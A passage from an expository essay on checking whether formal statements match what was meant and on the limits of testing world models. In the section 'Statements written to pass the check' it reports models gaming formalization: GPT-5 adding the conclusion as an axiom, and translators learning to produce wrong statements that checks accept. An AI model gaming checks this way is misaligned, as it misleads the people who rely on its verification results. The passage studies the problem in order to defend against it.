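These cases are also a poor guide to how often statements go wrong, because they include only mistakes that somebody noticed. A claim to have solved a million-dollar problem attracts dozens of volunteers within hours, but a routine lemma in an AI-written library may have no human reader at all. Even Fonseca and his colleagues, who searched systematically, could count only the mistakes they found in three research prototypes, and a different team might have found more. To estimate an error rate, researchers need a set of statements whose correct meaning they already know, so that they can count how many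 a person or a machine gets wrong.

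## Experiments on whether a formal statement matches what was meant

Researchers have tried to measure how often formal statements are wrong by using collections of statements already labelled right or wrong. Most study autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary language into formal statements. To check a translation, they prove it equivalent to an expert's version, ask a language model to judge it, test it on examples of right and wrong behaviour, or have people read it.

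### One sentence in two formal versions

Suppose someone asks for a program with the sentence "Given a non-empty list of numbers, return the largest." Call the items a₀, a₁ and so on up to aₙ₋₁, and call the program's answer *r*. Here are two formal versions:

- Version 1: *r* is in the list, and aᵢ ≤ *r* for every i ≤ n − 1.
- Version 2: *r* is in the list, and aᵢ ≤ *r* for every i < n − 1.

Version 1 is right. Version 2 skips the last item, so for the list 1, 2, 3 it allows the answer 2 as well as 3. Every correct program also meets version 2, so a kernel would accept a proof that it does, and nothing in the proof would reveal the mistake.

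| Method | What happens with version 2 | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Prove it equivalent to an expert's reference | The proof fails if the reference is version 1, because of the answer 2 for 1, 2, 3 | The reference |
| Have a model compare it with the sentence | The model may notice the skipped item, or may read what it expects to find | The model |
| Have one model translate it back into English and another compare | A good translation mentions "every item except the last", which plainly differs from the sentence | Both models |
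| Try examples | Version 2 rejects the answer 1 for 1, 2, 3, as it should, but accepts the answer 2 | Whoever chose the examples |
| Ask a person to read it | The reader has to notice "<" where "≤" belongs | The reader's care |

If the expert made the slip and the reference is version 2, the first method accepts version 2 and rejects version 1.

### Proving a statement equivalent to a reference

In Lean, an equivalence proof shows that each statement implies the other. This is a reasonable test for the two versions above, which are true of some answers and false of others. It works badly for theorems, because any two proved theorems imply each other. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational". Lean's library contains proofs of both, so a prover can show that they are equivalent without finding any connection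 between them. A stronger prover will find more of these uninformative equivalences.

The BEq method is meant to avoid this by allowing the prover only a short list of commands. It assumes one statement, looks for a proof of the other, and then repeats this with the two swapped. Its successor, BEq+, uses fixed strategies in place of a language model. According to *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024), BEq+ recognised 48.3% of the correct translations in a test collection called ProofNetVerif, up from 30.9% for a simpler version of the method, but still wrongly rejected more than half.

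Li and colleagues restrict the steps a proof may contain instead of restricting the prover. They permit only steps such as rearranging the logic, changing variables, or rewriting with an equation already in Lean's library, and their program checks the finished proof object for any other kind of step. They tested this on 1,303 pairs of reference and candidate statements from ProofNetVerif. People had labelled the pairs, and the team then reviewed those labelled equivalent. Of the 934 non-equivalent pairs, their method wrongly accepted none and BEq+ wrongly accepted 10. Of the 369 equivalent pairs, their method wrongly rejected 127 and BEq+ wrongly rejected 141.

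They also had GPT-5.6 Sol write the proofs. Under two of the four prompts, the model proved both directions for 43 and 45 of 104 non-equivalent pairs, and Lean accepted those proofs. The audit of the proof objects rejected all of them and, under the best prompt, certified 330 of 407 equivalent pairs. As with a proof checker, an untrusted model does the search and a fixed rule decides what to accept. But the rule compares one formal statement with another, so a candidate that copies a mistake in the reference still passes, as Li and colleagues point out.

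*SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) breaks the reference into simpler consequences, called shadows. Version 1 would split into "*r* is in the list" and "no item is larger than *r*". A candidate passes if it implies every shadow and the shadows together imply the candidate. Version 2 fails because it does not imply the second shadow.

They applied this to 178 postgraduate and research-level problems. The best AI system produced 110 answers that compiled in Lean, but only 20 passed the shadow checks. Two mathematicians then judged the compiled answers from six other set-ups by hand. The published rates correspond to 242 answers, of which the mathematicians considered 43 faithful:

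| Test | Wrongly accepted, of 199 | Wrongly rejected, of 43 |
|---|---|---|
| The answer compiles in Lean | 199 | 0 |
| BEq+ | 12 | 35 |
| Majority of nine votes from three language models | 13 | 39 |
| Shadow checks | 0 | 3 |

According to Han and colleagues, BEq+ accepted wrong answers because it compares only the final theorem. Answers to these problems usually need their own supporting definitions, and BEq+ can miss an error in those, such as the ⊆ typed backwards in the earlier example. The shadow checks agreed with the experts almost perfectly, but someone first had to write a correct reference for every problem. The team withdrew one topology problem after finding an error in its reference.

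### When the reference is wrong

*CLEVER* (2025) is a set of 161 small programming tasks in Lean. An AI system gets an English description, writes a specification, and has to prove it equivalent to a hidden one written by a person. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three AI agents on all the tasks and audited the hidden specifications using the problems the agents reported. They found that 80 of the 161 were arguably wrong. CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted every finding.

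In 21 tasks, the specification reflected a misreading of the English description. Mistakes in writing Lean affected 48 tasks. The most common, in 15 tasks, was writing "and" instead of "if … then". For example, "if the input is positive, then the output is its square root" becomes "the input is positive and the output is its square root". No program can meet the second version, because the input can be negative. In another 12 tasks, Lean grouped the symbols differently than the writer intended.

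Proving programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty specifications. For most of the rest, the agents wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty specification. This is easiest when the fault weakens the specification, as in version 2.

In 13 more tasks the reference was sound, but the agents kept producing a different, equally defensible reading of the English. Most such disagreements concern inputs at the edge of what the description covers. If the sentence about the largest number had not included "non-empty", for instance, one specification might forbid empty lists and another might require the answer 0. An equivalence test with one reference would have to reject one of these, although neither would contradict the sentence. The dispute over the force in the Navier–Stokes problem was a larger disagreement of the same sort.

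The test also accepts some meaningless equivalences. CLEVER requires a proof that any program meets the first specification exactly when it meets the second. If no program can meet either specification, this claim is true however the two differ. Claude proved two such equivalences during the audit.

Sosso and colleagues' best agent, Claude, wrote specifications that the team considered valid for 159 of the 161 tasks, but it could prove only 67 of them equivalent to the reference specifications. The count of 159 is less certain than the count of 80 faults, because it rests on the agent's own judgement, which the team inspected but CLEVER's developers did not review.

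### Asking a language model

A language model can read the English sentence directly, without a reference. *CriticLean* (2025) presents a model trained to criticise Lean translations, along with a benchmark built using expert review and automatic checks. *MathAtlas* (2026) tested the model on new material. The larger version was right 82.6% and 86.4% of the time on two earlier benchmarks, but only 80% on the new definitions and 75% on the new theorem statements. A smaller version fell to 68% and 56%. GPT-5.2 did better than the larger version on the new material and worse on the old, possibly because its instructions included examples from the new material.

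Judges also differ in how strict they are. In *ReForm* (2025), CriticLean generally gave higher scores than a general-purpose model, Qwen3, to the same translation systems, though the two ranked the systems in much the same order. Either judge is therefore good enough for choosing between systems, but the two may disagree about a single statement.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran a harder test in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*. They collected 92 problems with reliable labels, mostly from error reports and corrected versions, and asked models whether each problem contained each of six kinds of error. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but about three-quarters of its reports were false alarms. It did worst on errors in the wording of the original problem and on wrong translations of a goal or premise. It was also weak on wrong quantifiers and index ranges, the kind of slip in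 version 2. They recommend using models to decide what a person should read first.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep the judge from reading its expectations into the formal statement by dividing the work between two models. The first translates the formal statement back into English without seeing the original request. The second compares that translation with the request and never sees the formal statement. In one example, a specification meant to describe removing the first item of a list instead describes removing the last. The translation contains the phrase "all elements except the last one", and the second model spots the conflict.

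They tested this on 3,234 pairs, each made up of a request and a formal statement in one of four languages, including Lean and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They made most of the wrong pairs by rule, for example by negating a theorem, changing a number or weakening a condition. They also reworded many correct statements without changing their meaning, so that a judge could not score well just by noticing edits. The table compares their method with a single model that was given both texts and the same hints about which differences matter.

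| Approximate rate | One model compares | Translate back, then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Lean: wrong statements accepted | 4% | 12% |
| Lean: right statements rejected | 30% | 13% |
| Dafny: wrong statements accepted | 8% | 5.5% |
| Dafny: right statements rejected | 14% | 8% |

Translating back made the judge more accurate on average in all four languages. In Lean, the judge rejected far fewer right statements but accepted nearly three times as many wrong ones, which is worse for safety. The model that translates back also must not see the request. When it could, the share of wrong statements the judge caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points.

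Part of the two-step method's advantage depends on a weak judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a stronger model, averaged between 91% and 95% across right and wrong statements in a single comparison. Once the single comparison had the hints, a variant of the two-step method scored within about a point of it. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, with statements written by a model and labelled by hand, in which translating back did clearly worse than a direct comparison. The statements in their own tests are all short, and in two of the four languages most of the wrong ones are negations, which are easy to catch.

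Using several models as judges adds less assurance than using several proof kernels. In Han and colleagues' experiment, each of three models voted three times on every answer. The majority accepted 17 answers, and 13 of those were wrong. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) explains that voting can also fail for translations, because a model tends to repeat its errors across attempts and different models can make the same errors. When several models misread an English sentence in the same way, someone has to ask the person who wrote it what they meant.

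### Testing a specification on examples

A specification should accept right answers and reject wrong ones, and people can test both without proving anything. Shuvendu Lahiri connects this idea to an earlier tool, TiCoder, in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024). In TiCoder, a test was correct if the user accepted it, and more complete if it ruled out more faulty programs.

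*VERINA* (2025) checks generated specifications for 189 programming tasks in Lean. Each task comes with examples of behaviour, typically 5 right and 12 wrong. According to Sosso and colleagues, VERINA first has a language model try to prove that a generated specification agrees with the reference, but this rarely gives a conclusive answer, so the result usually depends on the examples.

Twelve wrong answers would expose version 2 only if one of them was the largest of the earlier items in a list that ends with its largest number. Someone who had thought of that mistake would include such a case, but a random choice could easily miss it. Testing can miss many defects. Sosso and colleagues report that an earlier team's property-based testing, which generates many inputs automatically, flagged 18 of CLEVER's 161 specifications as defective, while their own audit found 80.

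Testing a specification on examples sometimes reveals faults that a reader misses. Amster and colleagues report that on a benchmark called Verus-SpecGym, a model judge missed a quarter of the faults exposed by running the specifications. Another approach is to try to write a useless program that meets the specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. This is a quick way to find specifications that require too little, provided somebody can tell that the program is useless.

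Some mistakes in a formal statement can be found without knowing what it was meant to say. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search Lean statements for false claims, contradictory assumptions and common traps. One such trap is that Lean's subtraction for non-negative whole numbers gives 0 for 2 minus 3. They ran the programs on 13 versions of five problem collections, about 10,000 problems with many repeats, and found 398 faults that Lean could confirm mechanically. About half were in a single collection. They then corrected 20 unprovable problems. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals; one solved 3 of the corrected versions and the other solved 2.

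Of these methods, this search is the most like exposing a faulty kernel with a proof of False, because a machine can confirm the fault without anyone having to interpret it. It finds statements that are faulty in themselves, such as those that are inconsistent or that no program can meet. Version 2 is consistent and programs can meet it, so the search would find nothing wrong with it.

### Asking people to read it

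Several of the experiments above use human judgement as the standard, which *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* calls the most reliable method available. There is less evidence on how often human readers are wrong, and some of it is discouraging.

Li and colleagues reviewed the 471 ProofNetVerif pairs labelled "equivalent" and changed 102 of the labels. The original readers had judged whether a candidate matched the English, while Li and colleagues judged whether it matched the reference, so the changes don't mean the readers were wrong a fifth of the time. Li and colleagues reconsidered 88 of the 102 labels because their own program had not accepted the pairs. They made every final decision themselves, but a team without a program to defend might have changed fewer. They did not review the pairs labelled "not equivalent", so they could find only pairs wrongly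 labelled "equivalent".

CLEVER's faulty references are also evidence of how reliably people check specifications, since people wrote them and published them as the standard. Amster and colleagues note that the developers of another benchmark for verified programs reviewed their own specifications by hand and found that about a tenth required too little and a further sixth translated the task poorly.

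*Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (Ilin and Nugent, 2026) examines an AI-written Lean formalization of a theorem by Alexander Grothendieck. The files compiled without gaps, but an expert reviewer found serious problems in the definitions. After a round of corrections, the AI agents had fixed most of the problems that a program could check, but they were still poor at choosing definitions. This is a single case, and most specifications will never get a reviewer with as much time and knowledge.

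Ordinary programmers are a better guide to how specifications will fare in practice. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in the specification language rated specifications for 14 functions on a scale from 1 to 5, and they rated the machine-written ones about as highly as the correct ones. This suggests that the machine-written ones were readable, but the study did not measure whether the students would have noticed a wrong one. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes an experiment, not yet run, that is closer to what is needed. Participants would answer questions about five specifications in two formal languages, and one specification would contain a deliberately wrong clause to catch people who answer from memory.

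People may do better when a tool asks them specific questions. In *Intent Formalization* (2026), Lahiri reports that developers wrote correct code more often on benchmark problems when a tool interactively helped them formalise what they wanted. Most people who could not explain version 2 could say whether 2 is the right answer for 1, 2, 3. But their answer settles only that case, and the tool still has to find a useful case to ask about. Lahiri lists choosing the questions and validating specifications automatically among the unsolved problems.

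### Statements written to pass the check

Most of the error rates above are for accidental mistakes or errors introduced by a fixed rule. A check on statements, like a kernel, would also face sources that keep submitting attempts until one passes.

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut's *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) looked for such behaviour in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, using 303 logic puzzles in English. The models had to turn the premises into Lean axioms and then prove or disprove the conclusion. When doing both steps in one pass, the models usually reported failure if they could not find a proof, even when the prompt hinted that they could take liberties. A model judge found that 95 of 124 wrong answers came from faithful translations.

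The results changed when the models had to translate the premises first and write the proof in a second step, with the translation fixed. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 cases, and in 59 of them the new axiom was the conclusion itself. A program can catch this by comparing the axioms before and after the second step. DeepSeek-R1 did not change the axioms but sometimes mistranslated the premises in the first step, which this comparison cannot detect. In one of the one-pass runs, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, missed the error.

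The two-model check on Dafny wrongly accepted 5.5% of damaged statements. If each wrong statement had an independent 5.5% chance of passing, a source that submitted forty would have about a 90% chance of getting at least one accepted. Real attempts would not be independent, but a source that learned which errors the check tends to miss would need far fewer attempts. Li and colleagues warn that this can happen in training, since developers often use such checks to reward the next translator, which then learns to produce wrong statements that the check accepts.

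Han and colleagues keep their shadow checks secret for a similar reason, because a system that could see them might aim at the checks instead of the theorem. Lean's kernel doesn't need this secrecy. Its code is public, and people who attack it help improve it.

None of the methods is at once small, independent and reliable against a hostile source. Li and colleagues' audit comes closest in form, because its rule stays the same whoever writes the proof, but it is not a complete defence. They acknowledge that the permitted rewriting steps could in principle link any two statements the library proves equivalent, so they added further restrictions. The audit accepted none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs, but their search, which has similar restrictions, wrongly accepted at least one pair in another part of ProofNetVerif. The audit also depends on a correct reference. A language model can do without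 one, but nobody can read its weights and confirm that it judges correctly. Examples are easy to understand one at a time, but they cover only the cases somebody thought to include.

A new system has no specification already known to be correct, so proofs of equivalence are useful mainly for comparing translators, or for comparing two specifications that people have written separately. The experiments cover single theorems and single functions, nearly all short enough to read in a few minutes. They do not cover specifications hundreds of pages long, or sentences such as "do not endanger pedestrians", for which two careful experts might never agree on a reference. Nearly all the formal statements are about numbers, lists and other mathematical objects. The logic puzzles are about people and things, but a puzzle's premises are true by definition, so the experiments did not test whether a model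 of the physical world was accurate.

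## How far testing can establish that a world model is accurate

Nobody can prove that a world model fits the world, so people have to test it. Tests cannot confirm a general claim, but they can support an upper bound on how often it fails. For the failure rates expected of the most critical systems, establishing a low enough bound would take hundreds of thousands of years of testing.

### The rule of three

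Suppose a claim fails with the same small probability *p* on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. This drops to 5% when *np* is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. So after *n* trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication. After 100 operations without the complication, a surgeon can rule out a rate above about 3% at that confidence level, but not a rate of 1%.

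Safety engineers often aim for much lower rates. According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), the most quoted target is the one for civil aircraft, which is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This target isn't excessive, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over its 30-year life, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the rule of three, supporting the target takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years.

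Testing several copies at once shortens the wait. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They calculated how long testers would have to wait, on average, to see one failure:

| Copies on test | Average wait for one failure |
|---|---|
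| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, noted that budgets for expensive systems rarely allow more than ten test copies. A carmaker could collect 3 billion hours of driving from a million identical cars in about eight years if each owner drove for an hour a day, but it would have to sell the cars before it had that evidence.

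Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help enough either. Butler and Finelli took six programs whose failure rates had fallen steadily as programmers removed bugs, and extended the trends to the aviation target. Finding the last bug alone would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so the remaining ones rarely cause failures. In one study of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. For the same reason, the errors left in a world model after long testing will probably be ones that rarely show up.

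Some software can be tested much faster than it runs in use. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a day needs only 1.3 years of testing if testers can run ten inputs a second. Littlewood and Strigini observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back after 20 years, that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether to trust the test equipment and whatever judges the answers.

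These shortcuts help little in testing a world model, because the right answers must come from observing the world. If a model predicts the state of a road tomorrow, testers must wait until tomorrow to check the prediction. They can also test the model on past days, but only those that somebody recorded.

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, highly recommends statistical testing of software at its most demanding level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

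### What prior knowledge can add

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics gives them a way to include it. They start with a probability for each possible failure rate λ, then adjust these probabilities as results come in. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of each rate shrinks in proportion to e^(−λ*t*₀), so high rates lose the most. If the tester began by treating all rates alike, the chance that the system will run for another *t* hours without failing is

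*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To establish an even chance that it will run for a billion hours without failing, testers would have to observe a billion hours of operation without failure.

A tester who starts out more optimistic about a system ends with a higher estimate of its reliability, but nearly all of the increase comes from the initial optimism. Littlewood and Strigini consider a tester who has seen a system run for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In their two worked examples, the tester must have put that chance at 46% in one and almost 50% in the other before the test started.

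A developer's record with similar systems could justify some optimism. If a method has succeeded in all *n* projects so far and nothing else is known, a standard formula puts the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in twelve. The formula also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

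Several teams could build world models separately and act only when the models agree. This adds a great deal of assurance if the models' mistakes are unrelated. Butler and Finelli give the example of three programs that vote on each answer, where each program fails on one run in a million. If the failures are independent, at least two programs will fail together on about three runs in a trillion.

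To test the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 such versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one team's version fails on an input, another team's is more likely to fail on it too. Separately built world models probably also tend to fail on the same cases.

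Testing can't easily show that the mistakes are independent. Butler and Finelli imagine two versions of a program that fail together once in ten million hours. A tester who ran both for 100 years would most likely never see them fail together, yet the system would be about a thousand times less reliable than if the versions failed independently.

### How errors add up over many steps

A world model typically predicts one step at a time, but people want to know what will happen over thousands of steps. A simple bound limits the total error that can build up from small errors at each step.

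The bound uses total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If the true chance of a skid is 3% and the model's estimate is 1%, the distance is at least 0.02. If the model's next-step probabilities are within a distance ε of the truth for every state and action, and the same controller acts in the model and the real system, then the model's probability for any event over H steps is off by at most Hε.

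The bound follows from comparing a series of worlds that mix the truth and the model. World 0 follows the model at every step, World 1 follows the truth for one step and the model after that, World 2 follows the truth for two steps, and so on up to World H, which follows the truth throughout. Worlds 4 and 5 differ only at the fifth step, where the probabilities of the possible next states shift by at most ε in total. Everything afterwards works the same way in both worlds, so the probability of the event differs by at most ε between them. Going from World 0 to World H takes H such changes, so the probability of the event differs by at most Hε between the model and the truth.

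Suppose a system takes 10,000 steps, which last less than 17 minutes at ten steps a second. If people will accept an error of at most one in a million in the predicted chance of a disaster, then the error per step, ε, can be at most 10⁻⁶/10⁴ = 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

The bound is a worst case, and a real model's errors might partly cancel. They don't cancel if the true chance of disaster is ε at each step and the model puts it at zero. The true chance over H steps is then 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ, which is about Hε when Hε is small. A more cautious model, such as one that lists what could happen next without giving exact probabilities, has the same problem. Its ε is the chance that something happens that is not on the list.

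By the rule of three, showing that one particular outcome in one particular state has a probability below 10⁻¹⁰ would take 30 billion trials, or about 95 years at ten trials a second.

Testing the whole system directly takes just as long. To support a claimed rate of one disaster in a million runs, testers need 3 million runs without a disaster, each 10,000 steps long, which is again 30 billion steps. Testers could infer little about any other controller from those runs. A world model is useful because it lets people judge controllers they haven't tried, so it has to be accurate in states nobody has tested.

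For a quantity such as position, engineers usually bound the distance between the predicted and true values. This error can grow faster than the number of steps. Suppose a model adds an error of a thousandth of a millimetre at each step, and each step also magnifies the existing error by 1%. After 1,000 steps, the total error is about 2.1 metres, compared with one millimetre if there were no magnification.

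Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that errors built up this way in a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. They trained it to predict a planet's next position from its earlier ones. Its first predictions were only slightly off, but when it used them as inputs for later ones, the errors grew quickly, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the inputs during training made the predictions much more stable.

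### When conditions change and planners search for errors

The Hε bound requires the model to be accurate in every state. Tests usually measure average accuracy over the states the testers visited. A model can therefore do well in tests but badly in use if the system ends up in different states.

Conditions can change for ordinary reasons, such as new roads, different weather, or customers using a product in a new way. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies only to the environment where it was measured. They note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a figure from one environment to another. Monitoring a running system can help detect a change, but it cannot extend the original test results to the new conditions.

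An AI system can also change the conditions by behaving differently. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes an agent trained in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulator. One version used a world model that stayed fixed during training. As the agent learned, it visited different states, and the share of steps whose results the fixed model predicted exactly fell from 81% to 68%. For a world model that kept learning alongside the agent, the share stayed between 84% and 86%. That model also predicted about three-quarters of the steps that ended an episode, compared with about half for the fixed model.

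Updating the model clearly helped, but a proof made with the old model would not cover the updated one.

Random testing can overstate how reliable a world model is for planning, because a planner chooses the actions that look best according to the model. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans, each with a true accident risk of 1%. The model gives the right risk for 999 of them but leaves out a hazard in the last one and puts its risk at zero. Random checks would find the model right 99.9% of the time, but a planner looking for the lowest risk would pick the plan with the wrong estimate every time.

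The same thing happens on a smaller scale if the model has no glaring mistakes. If its estimates for 1,000 equally good plans contain random errors, the plan that looks best will usually be one with a large error in its favour. If the errors follow a bell curve, the model overrates that plan by about 3.2 standard deviations on average. A more powerful planner compares more plans, so it is more likely to find whatever errors the model contains. It can do this without trying to deceive anyone, just as an AI system can stumble on a kernel bug while looking for a proof.

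If a world model is faulty, a proof that a plan is safe offers no protection, because it would show only that the plan is safe according to that model. Testers can test the plans that the planner prefers and correct the model where it is wrong. But after each correction, the planner may choose a different plan, which also needs testing.

### Learned models that predict well for the wrong reasons

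Engineers can at least examine the equations of a world model they write by hand. Increasingly, though, AI developers train a neural network to predict what happens next and use it as the world model. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that accurately predicts the motion of planets has learned the physics behind it.

Researchers simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting a sun under Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

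Newton's laws predict an orbit from its state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned these laws should use the state when it is trained on a new task with little data. They made 100 small datasets in which the answers depended only on the state, trained a copy of the network on each, and examined its answers for other orbits. For comparison, they did the same with an "oracle", a simple model given the true state. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

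In another test, the researchers trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. A program then searched for the formula that best described the network's answers. For five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, none Newton's. In one formula, the force depended on one of the masses but not on the distance. When given the oracle's answers, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

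They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, in case the sun's enormous mass had hidden the physics. The results were just as poor. Networks trained on the board game Othello had a similar problem. Their top-ranked move was legal about 90% of the time, but when Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. It had apparently learned little about the board beyond what it needed to choose legal moves.

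A network that predicts orbits this well is accurate enough for predicting more orbits of the same kind, whatever it does on other tasks. But a safety proof may depend on circumstances that were rare or absent in the training data, and good predictions on familiar cases are much weaker evidence about those. The test also needs someone to specify the right structure in advance, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge. They could do that for gravity and Othello, but in most situations where people would want to use a learned world model, there is no known structure to compare it with.

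Liu and colleagues, in the study that saw planets flying off, looked for the cause of the failure. The 2025 network had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. It had learned only a rough map of space, which made it hard to work out distances, let alone forces. Liu and colleagues gave their own networks continuous coordinates and varied the number of past positions that the networks could use. Then they checked how accurately a simple linear formula could read certain quantities off the networks' internal values:

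| | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force (R²) | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape of the elliptical orbit (R²) | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Long-range predictions | Worse | Better |

The network given only two past positions seems to have worked with forces, as Newton did. The one given 100 seems to have fitted an ellipse and continued it, like the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who described the shape of the orbits before Newton explained it. The ellipse-fitting network made better predictions, partly because it coped better with noise, so developers choosing between the two by testing predictions would have picked the one without the underlying law. But an ellipse would be no use for predicting, say, the path of a spacecraft that fired its engine halfway round.

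Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would do better in unfamiliar situations. Their experiments used a simpler set-up than the 2025 study, and they, like Vafa and colleagues, had to know which quantities to look for.

*World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) calls an agent's real-world performance the "gold standard" test of the world model it trained in, though a poor guide to what went wrong. This seems right for measuring usefulness, but success is weak evidence of accuracy. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) compared agents trained to predict the true next observation with agents trained on mismatched ones. In three settings, training on mismatched observations lowered prediction accuracy by 15% to 62% but changed the success rate on a first attempt by less than 3%. The agents evidently did not need accurate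 predictions to do their tasks.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, also found that rewards for completing a task do not show whether a model has learned accurate dynamics. They propose a more direct test for models that compress what they observe into an internal code. The test starts from one situation and compares the code for what really happens one step later with the code the model predicts for that step. If the model is faithful, the two codes match. This is easy to check in a simulation, where researchers can run the true dynamics from any state, but in the real world they can compare only the situations that actually occur.

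Learned models can still be useful for comparing systems. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested control policies inside three video-generating world models, using one training run of each, and found that the results had correlations of 0.61 to 0.69 with the policies' real-world success. That could help a developer decide which policy to try first. But a correlation of 0.69 leaves about half the variation in real-world success unexplained, so it could not support a claim about a one-in-a-million risk. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, calls evaluation "the central unresolved problem" for world models in that field and warns that a model can produce convincing images that are physically wrong.

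### Can anyone verify a model of nature?

Earth scientists were familiar with the problem that two different models can fit the same data. In their 1994 *Science* paper, *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system. They used "verify" to mean establishing that a model is true, which is not how engineers use the word.

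Natural systems are open, so models of them always rely on incomplete information. A groundwater model, for example, depends on how easily water flows through the rock at every point, but geologists can measure this in only a limited number of places. A correct prediction also does not prove a model, just as a wet street does not prove that it has rained. Different models can produce the same results, and two errors in one model can cancel out.

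They accepted that observations can confirm a model, and that more numerous and varied matches confirm it more strongly, but this confirmation is always partial. They also objected to calling models "validated" because policymakers could take the word as a promise that the predictions are reliable.

Some modellers thought this set the standard too high. The ecologist Edward Rykiel replied in 1996 that validating a model only means showing that it is accurate enough for a particular purpose under particular conditions. By that definition, engineers routinely validate models. The argument he was answering also applies to every scientific theory, including the ones people use to build bridges, so by itself it gives no reason to distrust one model more than another.

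I think the replies succeed as a defence of ordinary modelling, but they leave a guarantee in much the same position.

Testing cannot support the claim that a world model is accurate enough to keep accidents below one per billion hours.

Littlewood and Strigini describe a way to quantify the remaining doubt. Let P(A) be the probability that all the assumptions behind a proof hold. If the proof rules out failure when they all hold, the chance of failure is at most 1 − P(A), even if the system fails whenever one of them is false. Engineers who are 99.9% sure of their world model can therefore claim only that the chance of failure is at most one in a thousand, however carefully a kernel has checked the proof. To claim one in a billion, they would have to be 99.9999999% sure of the model.

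### Where models have earned high trust

Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system is unusually easy to model. It has a few large bodies, almost nothing outside disturbs them, a simple law governs their motion, and people have measured their positions for centuries. Even so, Newton's theory was slightly wrong. Mercury's orbit shifts by about a hundredth of a degree more per century than the theory predicts, a discrepancy that Einstein explained in 1915. By then, astronomers had measured it and found it small, so they could still safely use the theory for most purposes.

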